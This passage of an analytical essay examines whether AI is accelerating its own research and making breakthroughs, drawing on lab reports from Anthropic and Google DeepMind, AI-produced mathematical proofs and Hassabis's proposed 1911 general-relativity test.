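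Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model takes 50 units of compute for each of two processes, and AI is good at improving only the second. Each time AI halves the compute the second process needs, the total falls, from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, but never below 50. A forecaster who extrapolated the early gains, which look like the start of an explosion, would be wrong within a few steps unless AI then learned to improve the first process.

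They also think AI progress might accelerate only in a narrow range of work. AI learns fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making training more efficient, writing code and proving theorems. Abilities that are harder to check could improve at their usual pace, in which case AI research would speed up much more than the economy.

### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Led" refers to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated closely with people on more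 than 90% of the work, but it did not reach AL5 on any of it. Anthropic produced the figures by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages.

The share of the work that AI does doesn't directly show how much faster research goes. If AI took over 26% of a project and finished its part instantly, and nothing else changed, the project would be only about a third faster. Other evidence from the company measures speed more directly, but it varies. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that in a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent claimed about four times as much output as without AI. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. METR had warned in its review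 of an earlier risk report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like the one of employees. The August statement is close to the speed-up of about 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's October visit. If "less than twice" is right, the gain per point is under about 4%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, contains two experiments that bear more directly on breakthroughs. One tested research judgement. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude proposed a next step, which Anthropic compared with the human researcher's own choice. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If this kind of judgement kept improving, it would remove one of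 the human bottlenecks, though choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project.

In the other experiment, Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and scored 23% on the experiment's measure of success. The agents nearly solved it after more than 800 combined hours of work. However, people had chosen the question, and the agents had a score to raise.

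By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the details. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to revise about 88% of the changes. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The company also questioned 12 senior staff and tracked an internal index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 a month afterwards.

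That pace is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few months of data can't distinguish a speed-up of that size from noise, so the report is good evidence against a doubling but weak evidence against a modest acceleration. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind the faster pace of its recent models. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that he also wanted to keep people overseeing the process, for fear of losing control of it. He gave no figure for the size of the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). His remark is compatible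 with the October report if the effect is around 30%, or if it had grown since that report.

### Whether AI already makes breakthroughs

All these measurements concern how fast AI improves, and most of that improvement comes from applying existing ideas. Code, data and training efficiency could keep improving for years without another discovery as important as the Transformer. The strongest evidence that AI makes discoveries of its own comes from mathematics.

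On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Roughly 45% of the papers included proofs that a computer can check line by line.

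Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n switches must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better algorithms had reduced this factor below two, and the hypothesis said that it must always stay above some fixed number greater than one. An algorithm whose running time grew like 2^√n would refute it. With 10,000 switches, the exponent would be 100 instead of 10,000. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's proof, which a computer has checked, and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that one of its models had found the central algorithm with no human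 input.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, again with AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

At least one of these results is a breakthrough in the sense that it opens a new line of work. Computer scientists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and they now have to find out which of those problems have faster algorithms. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous, but it is a less obvious case. Most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true, and many had published theorems that assumed it, so whether the proof opens a new line of work depends on what else its methods can do. Specialists would probably have counted many of the 372 problems as only useful steps.

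Mathematicians are getting breakthroughs from AI, and several came in a single autumn, but this burst may not be a lasting rise in the arrival rate. The problems had been open for decades, or in Riemann's case for 167 years, and a backlog like this produces a rush of answers once models become good enough, much as a shrinking diffusion lag produces a temporary speed-up. On the other hand, the model failed at about nine in ten of OpenAI's problems, so a better one would have plenty left to try, and solved problems usually suggest new ones. Over the next few years, it would be useful to count how many important results answer questions that did not exist in 2026.

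Few of these results feed back into AI. An algorithm can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis and still be too slow to use, since the hypothesis is about how running time grows as puzzles become very large. In the terms of Cunningham and colleagues, mathematics is a field where AI can accelerate without strengthening its own feedback loop much. Naam similarly expects superhuman AI in fields such as chess and formal mathematics, where a machine can produce unlimited practice problems and check every answer without waiting for people or the physical world. He doesn't expect it to spread quickly to everything else without a major new idea.

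### Solving a problem and founding a paradigm

People had already posed all of the famous problems that AI solved, and had stated them precisely enough that a proof would settle them for everyone. Kuhn called work on such problems normal science. The people who founded paradigms had to decide that the accepted questions were the wrong ones.

It is hard to train AI to make breakthroughs because there is no reliable way to score them. In 1543, rewarding a program for accurate predictions would not have favored Copernicus's system over Ptolemy's. AI research has the same problem on a smaller scale, since an automated researcher that ranked ideas by small experiments could have rated the Transformer a modest improvement.

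The distinction between doing normal science and founding new paradigms may matter less than it seems. If AI does normal science ten times faster, it should find the anomalies that lead to Kuhn's crises sooner, and people could develop the new paradigms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system that only tries to raise benchmark scores might come across a method for learning from very few examples, or for continuing to learn after release. Sutskever thinks today's models lack abilities like these. AI could also propose thousands of odd frameworks for people to judge, though the judging might then become the bottleneck.

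### General relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who expects AGI within two to three years, has proposed a test for this ability, according to the Free Press Journal. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen because much of the groundwork for general relativity existed by 1911, but Einstein still lacked the central idea, that matter curves space and time. He had published special relativity and had argued that the effects of gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over small regions. The mathematics of curved space, which Riemann had begun in the 1850s, was in print. Mercury's orbit turned about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory allowed, a discrepancy astronomers had known of since 1859.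 In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc, roughly half of what his finished theory predicts.

To pass, a system would have to reject the accepted picture of space, choose a branch of mathematics that few physicists used, and arrive at equations that give the right values for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. Examiners could check those values, so the test is fairer than asking today's AI for a revolution in physics and then arguing over whether it has produced one.

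The test would be difficult to run properly. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of text, and far less was written before 1912 than since, so a system might fail only because it had too little to read. Developers often make up for a shortage of text with synthetic text, but the models that write it could include hints if they know modern physics. The examiners would know the answer too. If they ask the system for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, they have already given it Einstein's question. If they ask only for something interesting about physics, they might have to search through a million replies for the right one, and would recognise it only because they know what to look for.

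Passing the test would also be little evidence of how often AI could make breakthroughs. Einstein already had the evidence he needed to develop the theory, though the observations that confirmed it came later. Many breakthroughs have had to wait for an instrument or an experiment. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in mercury in 1911, three years after he first liquefied helium, and an AI that could think like Einstein would still have needed liquid helium to make that discovery.
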